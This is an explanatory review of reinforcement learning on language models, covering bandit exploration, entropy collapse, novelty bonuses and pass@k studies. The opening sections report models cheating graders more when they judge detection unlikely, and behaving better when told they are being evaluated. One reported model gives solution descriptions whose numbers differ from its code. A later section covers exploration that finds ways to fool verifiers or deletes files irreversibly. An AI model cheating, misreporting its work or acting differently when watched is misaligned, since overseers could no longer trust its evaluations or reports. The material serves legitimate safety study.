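Suppose a reward-seeking model can earn 1 by cheating undetected, loses 1 if a grader catches it, and earns 0.4 on average by working honestly. If the chance of detection is $q$, cheating earns an average of $1-2q$, which is more than honest work earns only when $q$ is below 30%. The model would work honestly in a test where it estimated a 50% chance of detection, and cheat in a job where it estimated 10%. A model that avoids cheating for other reasons would also work honestly in the test, so the test couldn't distinguish the two models.

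There is some early evidence of this kind of sensitivity in a current model. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Claude models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, then added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rates were:

| Model | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
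| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.2 cheated less than its predecessor in both cases, which looks like progress. But its behaviour also changed much more than its predecessor's in response to an added line saying that someone was measuring it. That line may only have made it clearer that shortcuts were unwelcome, so the change isn't proof of reward-seeking. The work took only a couple of days and covers one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

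The same post shows how cheating can escape notice. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 scored equally on Gray Swan's test, but on a wider set of environments, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. Some of the cases the grader marked as cheating looked like false alarms at first, because Fable 5.2's descriptions of its solutions sounded honest, but the numbers in those descriptions differed from the ones in its code.

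Training against cheating may not remove reward-seeking. If a model cheats because it expects a reward, a penalty can teach it that this particular grader checks for cheating, but leave its motive unchanged. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that correctly predicts its grader's preferences may get as much reward as one that shares its developers' aims, in which case RL would not correct the difference.

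In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment as severe as the incidents showed. It has since added tests for the behaviours involved, including a hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the rules. It is also removing training environments that encourage misbehaviour, but reports that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models improve.

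Researchers can also look for signs inside the model. Højmark and colleagues cite work at Anthropic in which a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled RL episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. But a model can be aware of a grader without putting the grader's preferences first. To find out whether it follows the grader or the developers, researchers still need cases in which the model believes their preferences differ.

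## How should training balance exploration and exploitation?

Exploitation means repeating what has worked, and exploration means trying something that might work better. RL needs both, because a policy that only repeats its successes may never find a better method, while one that keeps experimenting doesn't learn to use its best method reliably. RL on language models tends to exploit more and explore less as training goes on, and the simple corrections all have drawbacks.

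### Two slot machines

Suppose a gambler has played one slot machine 100 times, winning 0.6 coins per play on average, and another machine 4 times, winning 0.5. The first looks better, but four plays reveal little about the second. Researchers call this a two-armed bandit problem. The upper-confidence rule adds a margin for uncertainty to each average, and the gambler plays the machine with the highest total. Cesa-Bianchi, in *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, gives the score of machine $i$ as

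$$\bar{X}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{T_i}}$$

Here $\bar{X}_i$ is the machine's average reward, $T_i$ is the number of times the gambler has played it, and $t$ is the total number of plays. The first machine scores 0.6 + 0.30, or 0.90. The second scores 0.5 + 1.52, or 2.02, so the gambler tries it next. If its average stays at 0.5, the gambler goes back to the first machine after 54 more plays, because the second machine's margin shrinks each time the gambler plays it.

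Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, proved that the total loss from playing worse machines grows only with the logarithm of the number of plays. If two machines' true averages differ by 0.1, the loss is guaranteed to be at most about 2,200 coins in a million plays, compared with about 50,000 from choosing at random.

### Why counting doesn't work for text

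With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{2500}$ possible outputs of 500 tokens, and two long rollouts are almost never identical. If we counted how often each output had been tried, nearly every count would be zero, so the counts would not help us choose what to try next. Counting would also treat a paraphrase as a new option, even though it contains no new idea. Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych (2026) note in *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* that upper-confidence methods tend to scale poorly to problems with as many possible actions as language.

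The gambler can also choose which machine to play, and playing one doesn't change the other. But a language model explores only through the randomness in its own rollouts, and reinforcing one method makes the others rarer, so the model has fewer chances to learn about them.

### Entropy collapse

Suppose a model solves a type of problem with method A 80% of the time and method B 20% of the time. If A succeeds more often, an update might raise its share to 85%, which lowers the entropy of the choice from 0.72 bits to 0.61. If B succeeds more often and its share rises to 25%, the entropy rises to 0.81. Reinforcing a method therefore widens the policy while that method is the less common one, and starts to narrow it once the method becomes the more common one.

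Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derive a formula for this effect. In a simplified policy where each option $a$ has its own adjustable score, one update changes the entropy by about

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\, \text{Cov}_{a \sim \pi}\big(\log \pi(a),\; \pi(a)\, A(a)\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $A(a)$ is the option's advantage, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. If method A always works and B never does, the covariance in the example is +0.071 and entropy falls. In the reverse case, the covariance is −0.071 and entropy rises.

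A pretrained model's most probable answers are often its best ones, so the first case is more common. In a run with Qwen2.5-7B, Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed positive throughout training and was higher on easier prompts. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), a covariance approximation correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall in 42 of 44 intervals between saved checkpoints.

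Luck can also narrow the policy. If both methods work equally well but B happens to fail in a few groups, its share drops. B then appears in fewer rollouts, so it has fewer chances to recover.

Cui and colleagues ran RL on 11 pretrained models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the improvement in scores came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. The test score $R$ and the entropy $H$ followed the curve

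$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the training data. If $a$ is 10 and $b$ is 60, the score is 32.8 when the entropy is 1 and 48.9 when it is 0.1. At zero entropy the score reaches its ceiling of 50. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted the scores over the next 200 with a typical error of about 1 percentage point.

The curve is useful for forecasting but is weaker evidence about causes. As a policy learns to favour correct answers, its score rises and its entropy falls, so the two would be related even if low entropy did no harm. Cui and colleagues also acknowledge that other researchers found different patterns with other starting models or with training data from outside the policy. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) raises a separate concern, reporting that a greater loss of entropy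 goes with worse calibration, meaning that a model's confidence is a poorer guide to whether it is right.

### Too much entropy

High entropy can also accompany failure. In *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*, YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained two models with about 4 billion parameters each, using settings chosen because training collapsed under them. In all four combinations of model and dataset, the reward collapsed as entropy rose sharply.

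They then discarded every update that a formula predicted would raise entropy by more than a set amount, and all four runs stayed stable. When they also discarded updates that would lower entropy, training collapsed sooner than with no filter. Gemma3-4B on MATH-500, for example, collapsed at about step 250 instead of step 500. This is good evidence that some updates that raise entropy do harm, at least when training is already fragile.

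Entropy is therefore a poor target by itself. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of RL training, describes one set of runs in which entropy stayed high while accuracy fluctuated, and others that made useful progress with low entropy. It recommends monitoring entropy alongside validation scores.

### Sampling more widely

The simplest way to get more varied rollouts is to raise the sampling temperature $T$. This replaces each token's probability $p$ with $p^{1/T}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, a temperature of 2 changes them to about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07.

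Raising the temperature makes every unlikely token more likely, including nonsense. Suppose 10,000 unsuitable tokens have a total probability of 0.1% at a temperature of 1. A 100-token passage then has a 90% chance of containing none of them. At a temperature of 1.2, their total probability rises to about 1.4%, and that chance falls to 23%.

Raising the temperature also keeps the tokens in the same order of probability, and it changes the rollouts without removing the pressure that narrows the policy. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites evidence that a higher temperature delays entropy collapse but doesn't prevent it. Venkatkrishna and colleagues tested a method that raises the temperature when entropy gets too low. Compared with ordinary GRPO, it lowered the average score on six maths tests by 1.5 points for one 7-billion-parameter model and raised it by 0.4 for another.

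They propose adding small random noise to the model's parameters, which can change the order of the tokens. Their best version generates each group of 16 rollouts with four differently perturbed copies of the model. It beat GRPO by 1.1 and 1.5 points on the same tests. The averages have standard errors of 0.3 to 0.5 points, so the improvement is promising but not decisive.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR*, instead have the model continue a solution that a much smaller model began, on 20% of training prompts. This leads the larger model away from its usual opening steps, though the smaller model's reasoning isn't necessarily good. Training rewards were lower than with ordinary GRPO, which they treat as a drawback of exploration. The trained models still did better on maths tests in most settings, and their lead tended to grow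 with the number of attempts allowed.

### Entropy bonuses

Another approach adds a small multiple of the policy's entropy to the training objective, so that training rewards uncertainty as well as success. Entropy bonuses have long been used in RL, but *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) reports that they don't work consistently in language models. In Venkatkrishna and colleagues' comparison, a uniform bonus lowered the average score by about 0.6 points for one model and 2.4 for the other.

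A uniform entropy bonus is inefficient because most tokens in a solution involve no real decision. If a 500-token solution has ten points where the model could take a different approach, the bonus also rewards uncertainty at the other 490. The model can increase its reward by becoming less certain about punctuation or by giving more probability to nonsense. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found that entropy is naturally higher at words that direct the reasoning, such as "first", "because" and "however", and when a model checks or corrects its work.

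*PAEC* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore concentrates the bonus on likely decision points. It gives a position more weight if the model spreads probability across several plausible tokens, especially if the top two are nearly tied. It adds a penalty if the average entropy at these positions falls too far below its initial level. It ignores very unlikely tokens when calculating entropy, so the model can't increase the bonus by making nonsense more probable.

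With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, PAEC raised the average score on five maths tests from 35.5 to 41.6 when the model's most common answer to each question was the one marked. The average accuracy of single answers rose less, from 30.3 to 32.7, only 0.3 points above the next-best method. Three of the tests are AIME exams, where one more correct majority answer adds 3.3 points to that exam's score.

Cui and colleagues act on the tokens that reduce entropy most. Their Clip-Cov method blocks the update for a few randomly chosen tokens with high covariance, while KL-Cov penalises changes to the tokens with the highest covariance. The documentation page verl's *Recipe*, from a software library for RL, gives these averages for Qwen2.5-32B on seven tests:

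| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.8 |
| GRPO with looser clipping | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 52.2 |

For a 7-billion-parameter model, the average gain over GRPO was only 2.0 points. Venkatkrishna and colleagues found that KL-Cov scored 0.7 and 0.3 points below GRPO on their two models. *What Broke & Why* favors Clip-Cov over a uniform bonus or looser clipping, but describes a run in which the model's responses still shrank badly late in training.

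### Looser clipping

The clipping rule in PPO and GRPO holds back rare tokens much more than common ones. It usually lets training raise a token's probability by only about 20% before generating new rollouts. A token at 0.01 can therefore rise only to about 0.012. For a token at 0.9, the limit is 1.08, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1.

*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, raises the upper limit to 28%. A rare token's probability can then rise from 0.01 to 0.5 in about 16 rounds of rollouts instead of 22. The recipe keeps the lower limit at 20% because loosening it could push rare tokens' probabilities to zero.

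DAPO added five changes one at a time when training Qwen2.5-32B, raising its AIME 2024 score from 30 to 50. Looser clipping contributed 2 points and replacing groups without a learning signal contributed 8, although these figures could depend on the order of the changes.

Venkatkrishna and colleagues point out that looser clipping has no effect if training makes only one update from each batch of rollouts, because the policy hasn't yet changed from the version that generated them. When it does have an effect, it can raise entropy too far. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) found that looser clipping prevented entropy collapse but not a later stall in performance. Between steps 80 and 200, words such as "wait" and "perhaps" gave way to rigid templates built around "so" and "let". A policy can apparently have high entropy and still reason in much the same way each time.

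### Rewards for sets of answers

Ordinary RL rewards each answer separately, so it favours whichever method works most often. A pass@k objective rewards a set of $k$ answers if at least one is correct. A correct answer then raises the expected reward only if the others might all fail, so training is less likely to eliminate an unusual method that works where the usual one doesn't.

Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, show how to divide the credit. An answer's advantage is the average reward of sets that include it minus the average reward of equally large sets drawn from the other answers. For a group of four rollouts and $k = 2$, this gives:

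| Correct rollouts | Pass@2: each correct | Pass@2: each wrong | GRPO: each correct | GRPO: each wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.00 | −0.33 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +0.33 | −0.33 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

When three rollouts are correct, any pair contains at least one correct rollout, so the pass@2 objective doesn't change the policy. GRPO, by contrast, continues to reinforce the common answers. The pass@2 objective thus preserves variety but sacrifices reliability, which is a poor tradeoff for a user who asks for a single answer. It also provides no training signal when every rollout in a group fails, and it doesn't require the answers in a set to use different methods.

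PKPO, an earlier method, never gave an answer a negative advantage, which made its updates noisy. Takashiro and colleagues' version reduced the variance of the updates by 77% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Across five maths tests, its pass@256 was 2.4% higher than PKPO's for this model and 5.2% higher for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

### A separate model for exploring

A novelty bonus rewards rollouts that differ from earlier ones. Random network distillation, a technique from 2018, measures novelty without counting how often similar rollouts have occurred. A network with fixed random parameters turns each rollout's features into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict those numbers. The second network's predictions become accurate for familiar kinds of rollout, so a large error suggests that the rollout is unfamiliar.

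Such a bonus can encourage useless behaviour. A video game agent rewarded for surprise may stop to watch a screen of random noise, because it can never learn to predict the next image. Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, found a similar problem with text. When wrong answers could earn the bonus as well as correct ones, training became unstable, because a model could raise its reward by writing "novel garbage".

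Their method, Exploration-Distillation, gives the bonus only to correct answers and only to a model that nobody will use. The explorer's reward is

$$r = c + \lambda\, n\, \mathbb{1}\{c = 1\} + \ell$$

where $c$ is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, $n$ is the novelty, $\lambda$ is the weight of the bonus, and $\ell$ is a penalty of up to 1 point for excessive length. The lowest possible reward for a correct answer is 0 and the highest for a wrong one is −1, so novelty can never make up for a wrong answer. One round works as follows:

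1. Train one or more explorers from the starting model, using DAPO with this reward.
2. Keep the explorers' rollouts that reach the correct answer within a length limit and don't get stuck repeating themselves.
3. Choose the shortest remaining rollout for each problem, up to 500 in total.
4. Train a fresh copy of the starting model on these rollouts with SFT.
5. Train this student further with DAPO, using a reward for correctness alone.

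The student can then be the starting model for another round. Later rounds use new problems and a smaller bonus. The student learns from what the explorers found without inheriting their parameters, so damage to an explorer needn't affect the student.

### Results of Exploration-Distillation

Punjwani and Goldblum tested three small models on maths. Each standard run had 300 RL steps, with 4 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem. Exploration-Distillation divided these into 200 steps for the explorers and 100 for the student, with the short SFT stage as an extra. The baselines were GRPO, a variant called Dr. GRPO, and DAPO, which was the strongest of the three. The team also tested DAPO with the novelty bonus added directly and DAPO with four times as many steps. These are the average scores on five tests, with pass@1 first and pass@64 second:

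| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Ministral-3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 / 73.8 | 61.1 / 79.9 | 28.0 / 56.5 |
| DAPO | 45.6 / 74.6 | 62.6 / 81.1 | 29.6 / 60.1 |
| DAPO with novelty bonus | 45.1 / 74.4 | 62.2 / 80.8 | 29.2 / 59.2 |
| DAPO, four times the steps | 47.3 / 76.2 | 63.6 / 82.8 | 30.9 / 62.4 |
| Exploration-Distillation, one round | 48.9 / 77.8 | 64.7 / 84.5 | 32.2 / 64.6 |
| Exploration-Distillation, several rounds | 51.8 / 83.0 | 66.5 / 87.6 | 34.8 / 72.6 |

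With several rounds, Exploration-Distillation beat standard DAPO by 4 to 6 points on pass@1 and by 6 to 12 on pass@64. For Qwen3-1.7B, the gains levelled off at about three explorers and four rounds.

Adding the bonus directly to DAPO made the wording and the final answers more varied but slightly lowered the maths scores for all three models. It also lowered scores on tests of general knowledge, logic and instruction following to below the untrained model's. Punjwani and Goldblum explain that a maths reward can't detect or repair damage to abilities that the maths problems don't use. They suspect that longer runs would do more harm, though the losses here were modest.

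The table gives 21 scores for DAPO with four times the steps, covering seven values of $k$ for each of three models. Every score is within 0.01 of the midpoint between the scores for standard DAPO and one round of Exploration-Distillation. Separate training runs would be extremely unlikely to produce this pattern, so these scores are not good evidence that Exploration-Distillation beats longer training.

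The other comparisons also leave doubt about how much the novelty bonus contributes. The reported bonus weights for explorers range from 0.25 to 2. A run with a weight of zero would show how much of the gain comes from filtering a model's own answers, applying SFT and returning to RL. The student's RL stage also used one-fifth of the baselines' learning rate. Every run made one update per batch, so looser clipping had no effect and the DAPO baseline lacked its main tool for exploration.

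The stages worked better together in tests on Qwen3-1.7B. Filtered SFT followed by RL scored 52.8 on AIME 2024, compared with 50.1 for DAPO. Leaving out either the filter or the final RL stage reduced the score to 49.8. More novelty helped only up to a point. Raising the novelty weight from 0.5 to 2 increased an explorer's average number of different final answers per problem from 12.6 to 23.6, but reduced the student's from 9.9 to 7.9.

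### A wider search finds more errors in the reward

Wider exploration can turn up new ways to fool the verifier as well as good new methods. Suppose one rollout in 100,000 contains a trick that earns undeserved credit. A run of 19,200 rollouts, the same size as the runs above, has a 17% chance of including it. If a novelty bonus makes the trick ten times as common, the chance rises to 85%. Once the trick appears, RL can reinforce it. In the planted-flaw experiments described earlier, the two runs that never exploited the flaw might have found it with wider exploration.

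Exploration-Distillation reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. If the verifier accepts a wrong answer, the explorer gets the ordinary reward and possibly a large novelty bonus, because tricks that fool a verifier tend to be unusual. The filter checks correctness the same way, so the wrong answer can end up in the student's training data. Punjwani and Goldblum also found that the bonus generally made explorers' reasoning less faithful, meaning that the reasoning gave less support to the final answer, though the effect was mild by the last round. A verifier that checks only final answers can't detect unfaithful reasoning.

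Rewards for sets of answers have a related weakness when a reward model gives graded scores. If eight answers are equally good and the scoring errors follow a normal distribution, the highest score is too high by 1.4 standard deviations on average. An objective based on the best score in each set therefore disproportionately rewards answers that the reward model overrates.

A KL penalty can reduce this risk but also restricts exploration, so how widely a policy should search depends on how much developers can trust the reward. A policy can search much more widely with a reward from a proof checker than with one from a judge model using a short rubric. Developers could also test a reward by training a separate exploratory model with a strong novelty bonus, inspecting its strangest successes, and correcting the reward before they train the model they intend to release.

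### When exploration affects the real world

An agent that explores with real files, customers or machines can do damage before any reward arrives, whereas a failed rollout in maths wastes only computation. If the agent deletes files, a low reward would make it less likely to do so again but wouldn't restore them. If one rollout in 10,000 includes an irreversible deletion, a run of 19,200 rollouts would include about two. If wider exploration made such deletions ten times as common, there would be about 19.

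Developers can have agents explore in a simulation or on copies of the data. They still need to do this when they use a separate explorer, because it acts during training even if nobody deploys it. But a simulation has flaws, and a policy that searches widely is more likely to find them. It might learn, for example, that repeating a payment is harmless because the simulated bank ignores duplicates.

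The upper-confidence rule can be dangerous when mistakes can't be undone, because it favours the options the gambler knows least about. A cautious gambler could subtract the margin instead of adding it. The first machine would then score 0.30 and the second −1.02, so the gambler would stay with the first and never find out whether the second was better.

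## Can reinforcement learning find solutions the starting model could not?

RL often makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, without enabling it to solve new ones. In some controlled experiments, though, RL has taught models to combine familiar steps into solutions that the starting model almost never produced in a thousand attempts. Language models give almost any text at least a tiny probability, so in practice "could not" means "did not within a fixed number of attempts".

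### One attempt and many

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RL with verifiable rewards on maths, coding and questions about images. The starting models included Llama-3.1-8B and versions of Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Each model had up to 128 attempts per problem on most of the maths tests, and up to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, two sets of competition problems.

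The RL models did better with one attempt, but the starting models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science and maths problems, the 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, its pass@k on that problem is $1-(1-p)^k$. Suppose a starting model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time, and RL raises its success rate to 90% on six of them but reduces it to zero on the other four. Average pass@1 rises from 5% to 54%, while average pass@128 falls from 99.9% to 60%.

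In one experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it on 821 others:

| RL steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

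After 150 steps, pass@256 was only slightly below the starting model's. When the team tried six RL algorithms, pass@256 on the new problems ranged from 67.0 to 69.7, and three of the algorithms scored slightly higher than the starting model. Pass@256 declined more clearly with longer training.

The RL models also solved few problems that their starting models had not. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter starting model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL version solved 19, all of them among those 23. In a sample of coding problems, the RL model solved one that its starting model had missed, but failed on four that the starting model had solved.

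Yue and colleagues think pretraining both helps and limits RL. It makes sensible answers likely enough for RL to find rewards among a vast number of possible texts, but attempts that depart from familiar patterns are usually nonsense and earn nothing. SFT on a stronger model's solutions doesn't have this limit, and a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs beat its own starting model however many attempts both were given. But DeepSeek-R1 had already been trained with RL, so this comparison shows that a model can learn from a stronger one without showing how the stronger one improved.

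### Lucky guesses

With enough attempts, a model can get the right answer for the wrong reasons. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A random guesser would have a 0.1% chance of being right on a single try, a 23% chance of being right at least once in 256 tries and a 64% chance in 1,024.

To check whether the starting model's correct answers were lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind them for some of the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the model solved 25 problems in less than 5% of its attempts, and 24 of them had at least one solution with sound reasoning. On AIME 2024, the same was true of five out of six problems, leaving out one unclear case. A guess is also very unlikely to pass a coding test suite, yet the coding results showed the same pattern as the maths results. Lucky guesses therefore can't explain all of the results, although the team checked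 only a few dozen problems by hand.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, checked far more solutions by using a language model as the judge. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning (the "chain of thought") are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained using the DAPO recipe. The starting model caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the RL model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for every number of attempts up to 1,024.

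The advantage was less apparent on two easier maths tests, where the starting model soon found sound solutions, and there was no improvement on Minerva. An 8-billion-parameter model judged the solutions, though it was much smaller than the models that produced them. Wen and colleagues had it check each solution several times and confirmed some of its verdicts by hand, but they acknowledge that it makes mistakes. Their definition also requires complete reasoning, so a starting model that skips steps may lose credit for a sound idea.

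Rewarding correct answers can improve reasoning. Suppose 20% of rollouts reason correctly, and that correct reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and faulty reasoning 10% of the time. In a large group, the average GRPO advantage is +1.46 for correct reasoning and −0.36 for faulty reasoning, so training favours correct reasoning even though the reward depends only on the answer. This requires the model to reason correctly some of the time already, so it doesn't show that RL can find reasoning the model never produces.

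### Longer and more varied training

Another reply is that the earlier RL runs were too short and too narrow. The 2025 paper on ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) argues that long training can enable a model to solve some problems that the starting model fails even with many attempts. According to Wen and colleagues, ProRL's developers suspected that earlier experiments had covered a single field and stopped before the model had really begun to explore. They found new patterns of reasoning but also acknowledged some loss in pass@k.

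In the table above, the longest run had the lowest pass@256, so more steps alone aren't enough. That run used only 2,000 problems from one field, so it doesn't test training that is both longer and broader. Wen and colleagues also cite AceReason-Nemotron, a 2025 project on maths and code, which reported statistically significant gains for up to 1,024 attempts. Its lead held up especially well on recent coding problems, where guessing is hard.

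### Combining known skills

RL could also produce new solutions by making each step of a long solution more reliable. Suppose a problem takes six steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. The model will then solve the whole problem one time in a million, so RL would almost never find a solution to reward. But it will solve two-step problems 1% of the time, which is often enough for RL to make progress. If training on those problems raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model will solve the six-step problem 53% of the time. That solution is new for practical purposes, even though training only made steps the model could already take more likely.

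In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested something similar with invented functions that change strings of letters. For example, $f$ might reverse a string and $g$ might double its first letter, so $g(f(\text{cat}))$ is "ttac". The model first learned the individual functions through next-token training, then practised combining them with RL. It learned to handle pairs it hadn't seen combined, and chains of more than two functions, which were not in its RL training. The skill carried over to a different task as long as the model already knew that task's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data had none of these effects.

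The model learned to combine functions only when the RL problems required it. Yuan and colleagues report in a blog post on the work that RL on single functions made the model very good at those but didn't teach it to combine them. This may explain why *OMEGA* (2025), which trained models on separate maths skills, found that they usually failed when a problem needed two skills together. *Composition-RL* (2026) instead joined ordinary problems into pairs, so that solving the second required the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4% after this training, compared with 40.3% after ordinary RL.

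Researchers disagree about whether RL can teach a model to combine skills without earlier examples of combinations. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested models on arithmetic problems with three to five linked parts. RL helped greatly if earlier SFT had included some two-part examples, and not at all if SFT had covered only the separate skills. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a model trained with RL alone stayed below 3% on chains of four string functions. After a supervised warm-up on combinations, the model scored about 40% or 48%, depending on the set of functions, and RL raised these scores to about 50% and 61% with half as many training tokens.

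The difficulty of the problems at the start of RL may explain part of the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues let the model practise on short combinations, whereas the other two studies began RL on longer ones, where early successes are much rarer. In their survey, Hu and colleagues similarly argue that RL extends what a model can do only when SFT has supplied the basic skills.

Combining existing skills also has limits. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter model learned to write programs that simulate moving objects. After RL, it solved 60–70% of problems that combined features in new ways, up from almost none. It still solved almost none of the problems that needed a qualitatively different approach.

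### A task where every step is visible

It's hard to know whether an ordinary language model lacked a method before RL or just used it rarely. To avoid this problem, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small model from scratch on an artificial language. The model could replace certain groups of letters with a single letter, and for each problem, it had to reduce a long string to one letter. The reward depended only on the final letter and the format.

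The model had a limit of 256 tokens, and solving the harder problems one rule at a time took more than that. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems, with 1,024 attempts at each. After RL, the model could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts.

It did so by inventing shortcuts. If the rules turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", the model can go from "bae" to "a" in one step. Pretraining had included only applications of single rules. During RL, the model first got better at those, and after about 12,500 training iterations it was using shortcuts more often than single rules. SFT on the model's own successful rollouts improved performance faster at first but then stalled. It trained the model to copy everything in a successful solution, including invalid steps that did no harm there. With RL, the model also learned from the failures in which those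 steps appeared.

This is some of the clearest evidence that RL can build a procedure the starting model didn't use. But the starting model failed partly because of the token limit, and with a longer limit it might have solved some of the same problems step by step. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect when Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained language model, simplified logic circuits. After RL, it found valid short solutions in 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before.

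### Training on problems already solved

If RL can find new solutions, pass@256 should rise, yet it often falls. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that gains on new problems are hidden by losses from continuing to train on old ones. With eight rollouts per problem, a single success suggests a success rate of 1/8. Pass@256 for that problem is then

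$$1-\left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{256} \approx 1 - 1.4 \times 10^{-15}$$

Further updates on this problem can't noticeably raise its pass@256, but they still shift probability from rarer solutions to the ones the model samples most often.

One success in eight attempts gives only a rough estimate of the success rate, which might be just 1%. Even then, pass@256 would be 92%, leaving little room to improve it.

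The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes (epochs) through about 7,500 maths problems. The share of groups with seven or eight correct rollouts grew from 16% to 64%. Over the last three-quarters of training, from epoch 5 to epoch 20, average single-answer accuracy (pass@1) on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the average share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

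In another run, the model learned only from groups in which all eight rollouts had failed. Unlike GRPO, the training method gave each of these rollouts a negative signal. Pass@256 rose above the starting model's on the harder tests, probably because the model became less likely to repeat its usual mistakes, which left more probability for other approaches. ReLIFT instead uses demonstrations for problems where every rollout fails.

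A model may be able to solve a problem even if every rollout in a group fails. If it has a 99% chance of solving the problem within 256 attempts, all eight rollouts in a group will still fail 87% of the time. So the run preserved many rare solutions the model already had, and may also have found new ones.

### Gains and losses during training

Chen and colleagues also tracked 265 test problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. After two epochs of ordinary RL, the model solved 70 of them at least once. By the end of training, that number had fallen to 38, and the trained model failed 152 of the 711 problems that the starting model had solved.

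Some of these changes are due to chance. If the success rate on a problem stays at 0.2%, there is a 60% chance that 256 attempts will produce no correct answer, and the next 256 might produce one. Only 3 of the 38 gains had five or more correct answers, enough to make chance an unlikely explanation for a single problem. By the same standard, 32 of the losses were unlikely to be due to chance. So the evidence that the model lost old solutions during RL is stronger than the evidence that it found new ones.

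The proposed method gives most weight to problems the model rarely or never solves and ignores those it solves at least half the time. Its pass@256 matched the starting model's on one test and was 0.2 and 0.4 points higher on two others. On AIME 2025 it was 10 points higher, which is three more problems out of 30. Because each method was run only once, these results are better evidence that the method preserves the range of problems a model can solve than that it extends that range. Stopping after five epochs also avoided some of the decline seen with longer training.

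### When rare solutions disappear

In a related account, *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) argues that the problems a model risks losing the ability to solve during RL are those it initially solves less than 10% of the time but can often solve in 256 attempts. A correct method with a probability of 1% is missing from 92% of groups of eight attempts, so GRPO rarely reinforces it. Meanwhile, updates on other problems change the same parameters and can make the model's usual, wrong approach more likely. The correct method may disappear before the model has sampled it often enough for GRPO to reinforce it.

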